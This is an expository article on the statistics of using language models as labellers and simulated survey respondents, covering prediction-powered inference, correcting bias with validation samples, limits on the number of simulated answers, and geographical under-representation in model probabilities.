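The two samples are independent, so their variances add. The difference $Y - f$ is $-1$ for the 48 false positives, $1$ for the 16 false negatives and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $64/400 - 0.08^2 = 0.1536$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1536}{400}} \approx 0.020$$

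and the 95% interval is 54% plus or minus 4.0 points. The 400 readers' labels alone would give 52% plus or minus 4.9 points, and it would take about 610 of them to reach a margin of 4.0. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample. Running the model on a million complaints would reduce the margin only to 3.8 points.

This method has been called prediction-powered inference since a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review whose literature search ran to late November, relate it to an older survey technique that combines predictions for a whole population with errors measured on a random sample. They also give a version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. The best weight is

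$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, f)}{\text{Var}(f)\,(1 + n/M)}$$

which is about 0.67 for the complaints and gives 53.3% plus or minus 3.6 points. The weight matters more when the model is poor. If the model labelled complaints by tossing a coin, the unweighted estimate would still be right on average, but its margin would be 7.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. The best weight would then be zero.

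The correction depends on how the agency chose the 400. If staff had checked whichever complaints looked easy, the model's errors on those would be weak evidence about its errors on the rest. Hou and Wang show that an estimate from a non-random sample can still be unbiased if the recorded features of each item account for its selection and the analyst has correctly modelled either the selection or the labels. The analyst can't confirm the first condition from the data.

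### Why estimation needs human labels

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) divides economists' uses of language models on text into prediction and estimation. In prediction, the researcher uses a text to forecast an outcome that somebody records anyway, such as whether a bill passes Congress. The main danger is training leakage. If the model was trained on documents in the test sample, its score on them may overstate how well it would do on new ones.

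Ludwig and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016. Given the first half of each bill's description, it completed 344 word for word. When instructed to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. Its forecasts of whether bills would pass the House were right 91.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence of leakage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed and forecasting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% of the time. The safest remedy is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on documents that appeared after the weights were published.

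In an estimation problem, the labels are the data. For example, a researcher might ask how a bill's topic relates to its sponsor's party. Suppose expert readers would classify 12% of Democrats' bills and 8% of Republicans' bills as being about health. For every 100 Democratic bills, a model misses two about health, and for every 100 Republican bills, it wrongly labels two as being about health. The model labels 98% of bills correctly, yet it estimates that 10% of each party's bills are about health, so the difference between the parties disappears.

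In general, if $\beta^*$ is the regression coefficient that the readers' labels would give, the model's labels give

$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda_\Delta$$

where $\lambda_\Delta$ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. In the health example, $\beta^*$ is 4 points and $\lambda_\Delta$ is −4. A validation sample, which is a random subset that people also label, allows the researcher to estimate $\lambda_\Delta$ and subtract it. Without one, the researcher sees only $\beta$.

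Agreement among models can't replace these labels, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Models may also disagree. Ludwig and colleagues classified financial headlines as good or bad news with five OpenAI models and nine prompts, then related the labels to stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt could change the sign of the estimated relationship.

To test the correction, they used bills whose topics trained annotators had already labelled. For each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, they repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. Estimates from the model's labels alone were substantially biased in most combinations, and in many their intervals missed the target far too often. The corrected estimates consistently had little bias, and their intervals had approximately the right coverage. They also had a lower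 average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

All this assumes there is a human judgment worth reproducing. If a concept is so vague that no reader's label would be acceptable, a researcher could define it as whatever a particular model outputs. The estimate then has no measurement error by definition, but its meaning changes when the model is replaced. Ludwig and colleagues recommend studying where human and model judgments differ, which would at least help clarify the concept.

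### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also use models to simulate survey responses. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, and have it answer a questionnaire as that person might. Ludwig and colleagues treat this as another estimation problem, in which people's answers take the place of readers' labels. Simulated respondents can therefore supplement a human sample but can't fully replace it.

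Two things can go wrong: the simulated people may be the wrong mix, or they may give the wrong answers. Let group $g$ make up a share $p_g$ of the population and $q_g$ of the simulated sample, and let $\mu_g$ and $\nu_g$ be the average human and simulated answers. Hou and Wang split the error of the simulated average into

$$\underbrace{\sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,\nu_g}_{\text{wrong mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,(\nu_g - \mu_g)}_{\text{wrong answers}}$$

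In their example, a population has two equal groups, of which 30% and 70% say yes, so the true share is 50%. The simulation puts 70% of its respondents in the first group, where 40% say yes, and 30% in the second, where 80% do. Its total of 52% is close to the true share only because two errors nearly cancel. The wrong mix lowers the estimate by 8 points and the wrong answers raise it by 10. Correcting only the mix with census figures would make the estimate worse, raising it to 60%.

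Thousands of simulated answers can be collected for very little money, but if the model is biased, a larger sample makes a confidence interval less likely to contain the true population share. Suppose 45% of people would say yes and the model's simulated share is 50%. Hou and Wang calculate that a nominal 95% interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 simulated answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000, because the interval narrows around 50%.

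### How many people is a model worth?

One way to avoid false precision is to limit the number of simulated answers. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, choose this number with the help of similar questions that people have already answered:

1. Simulate many answers to each of these earlier questions.
2. For each number $k$, compute an interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to each question.
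3. Count the share of questions whose interval misses the average human answer.
4. Choose the largest $k$ for which this share, at $k$ and at every smaller number, is at most half the permitted error rate.

The limit is half the error rate because a human sample's average only approximates the population's. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average has about a 50% chance of falling on the side of the true value away from the interval, where the miss will show up. For 95% intervals, at most 2.5% of the earlier questions may therefore show a miss.

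If the new question and the $m$ earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and sample averages are equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the chance of covering the true value is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{2/m}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. This holds for any model. With 231 earlier questions and a 95% target, the guaranteed minimum is about 86%, although the miss rates that Huang and colleagues measured were close to or below their targets. Like a conformal guarantee, this one is an average over questions. Prediction-powered inference can give an interval with stated coverage for one fixed question, but only if some people have answered that question.

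Huang and colleagues interpret the chosen number as if the model passed each request to one member of a small, hidden group of randomly selected people. More requests would reveal more about that group but nothing about people outside it, so the useful number of answers depends on the group's size. They estimate this size by dividing $k$ by a factor they use to widen the intervals, which was 2 in their experiments.

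For 385 opinion questions put to the US public, GPT-4o was worth an estimated total of about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. For 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to estimate how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current systems could do better.

The figure of 58 probably makes GPT-4o look better than it is, because it depends on a very cautious interval formula. It corresponds to about 116 simulated answers. If those have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives an interval that extends about 0.55 either side of their average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A textbook interval from 58 real people with the same standard deviation would extend 0.13 either side. The method adds simulated answers until too many intervals miss the human average, so intervals only slightly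 narrower than 0.55 must have missed it on a few per cent of questions. The average of 58 randomly chosen people would rarely be that far off.

### Evidence from 2026

Hou and Wang found 27 studies that compared simulated answers with human ones and met their criteria. Of these, 23 examined the shares of people choosing each answer, and only two, including the work by Huang and colleagues, tested whether intervals had the right coverage.

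The estimated shares are often inaccurate. A 2026 study by Athena Chapekis and colleagues simulated answers to three recent US questionnaires, and the average error was about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. On questions that split the public evenly, a random sample of about 11 people would be about as accurate.

Models can predict a person's survey answers more accurately when they have more information about that person. In a November 2026 revision of their study of 1,052 US adults, Park and colleagues used a model to predict individual answers to a social survey. Accuracy was 60.4% with demographic details alone and 72.8% with an interview and other survey answers. When the same people answered the questions again, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The model came fairly close to this limit, but only after researchers had interviewed everyone, so the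 comparison should include the cost of the interviews.

Models reproduce average answers more easily than relationships between answers. Chen and colleagues found that, across 74 countries, simulated answers agreed with human ones on 77.8% of demographic associations but on only 48.1% of the cultural dimensions they tested. Xie and colleagues tested whether models reproduced the order of events in people's lives, and almost none of the simulated distributions passed.

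Models are more useful for ranking possible experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the observed effects in their main set of US survey experiments. The slope was 0.56, so a forecast difference of 10 points between two effects corresponded to an observed difference of about 5.6 points. A researcher who used the raw forecasts to plan a sample size could easily recruit too few people.

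Hou and Wang reanalysed these data together with a set of psychology and management experiments. GPT-4's effect was larger in magnitude than the human estimate in 68.4% of comparisons from psychology and management, averaged over studies, but in only 52.9% of those from the US surveys. The 95% interval for the second figure (44.7% to 61.0%) includes 50%, so it is compatible with no tendency to exaggerate. GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures may not apply to its successors.

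Combining simulated and human answers has brought modest gains so far. For one measure of diet, Krsteski and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight increased the effective sample size by about 14%. At that rate, 400 respondents would be as informative as 456. With the weight fixed at 1, the simulated answers reduced precision, as they would for the coin-tossing model.

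### Can a model estimate human averages directly?

A more ambitious proposal treats the trained model itself as a survey estimate. In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) argues that a model trained on enough human responses learns the average response to each experimental condition. If $\mu_k$ is the human average in condition $k$, the model's estimate approaches $\mu_k + \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the error left because the network can't represent the true distribution exactly. If the network is flexible enough, $\epsilon_k$ goes to zero, and no method could predict people's responses with lower mean squared error.

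The result depends on the assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the target population. Yang acknowledges that selection bias in web text violates it. To see how much this matters, suppose 30% of adults support a proposal and supporters post about it five times as often as opponents. Their share of the posts is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 5}{0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.68$$

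A perfect network trained on these posts would estimate support at 68%. Its $\epsilon_k$ would be zero because it represents the posts exactly. The 38-point error comes from a separate term, the difference between the average post and the average adult, and collecting ten times as many posts would leave it unchanged. The posts are also not independent draws, since one enthusiast can write thousands of them.

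Yang also assumes that every condition of interest appears in the training data. This rules out questions about policies that nobody has discussed yet, which are often the questions a government most wants to ask.

Yang also argues that cheap simulated answers increase statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 100 human responses give a power of about 52%, while 1,000 simulated responses would give more than 99.9%. The calculation is correct if the model reproduces the human effect. But if people show no effect and the model shows a spurious one of 0.1 standard deviations, the same test, with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, would report an effect 17% of the time with 100 simulated responses and 89% of the time with 1,000.

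Predicting one person's response from another's is a low standard for comparing a model with humans. Yang notes that this gives twice the minimum squared error. Using the average of 100 people's responses instead gives an error only 1% above the minimum. To predict better than that average on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a model's estimate would have to be within 5 percentage points of the true percentage.

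Yang proposes checking a model against human data before relying on it. Because this requires human answers, the proposal is closer to prediction-powered inference than its theory suggests. Prediction-powered inference also uses the human answers to correct the estimate and calculate its margin of error.

### Text frequency and population share

Researchers can test what a model estimates by comparing the probabilities it assigns to countries with both its training text and population figures. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) measured the probabilities that ten models assigned to 127 countries after prompts such as "I live in". GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Canada therefore received about 35 times the probability that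 Pakistan did.

The researchers counted a country as under-predicted if its share of the world's English speakers was more than three times its probability under the model. Five countries met this criterion for all ten models: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. They then summarised the under-prediction in a single score,

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{under-predicted}} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

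where $p_i$ is the country's share in the reference data and $q_i$ its probability under the model. A score of zero means that no country falls below the threshold.

GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, scored 0.46 against English-speaking population and 0.08 against how often its training text mentioned each country. The mention counts themselves scored 0.46 against population. GPT-NeoX therefore estimated the mention counts fairly well but estimated where English speakers live poorly. Larger models did no better on population, which makes sense if even the small ones had already learned the mention frequencies.

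These are different parameters, and neither quite matches the apparent meaning of the prompt. A Canadian newspaper report about Pakistan counts as a mention of Pakistan even if nobody in it says "I live in Pakistan". The population figures are also rough, because they rely on self-reports of speaking English and include second-language speakers. Names split into several tokens also tend to receive lower probabilities. These problems could explain small discrepancies, but hardly a factor of 35. The models date from 2019 to 2023, and newer ones may have different probabilities after post-training.

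Schwöbel and colleagues also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to match the population shares. This greatly reduced the under-prediction, including on many prompts held out from training, and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by only about 5%. The fine-tuning worked because it used population data from outside the corpus.
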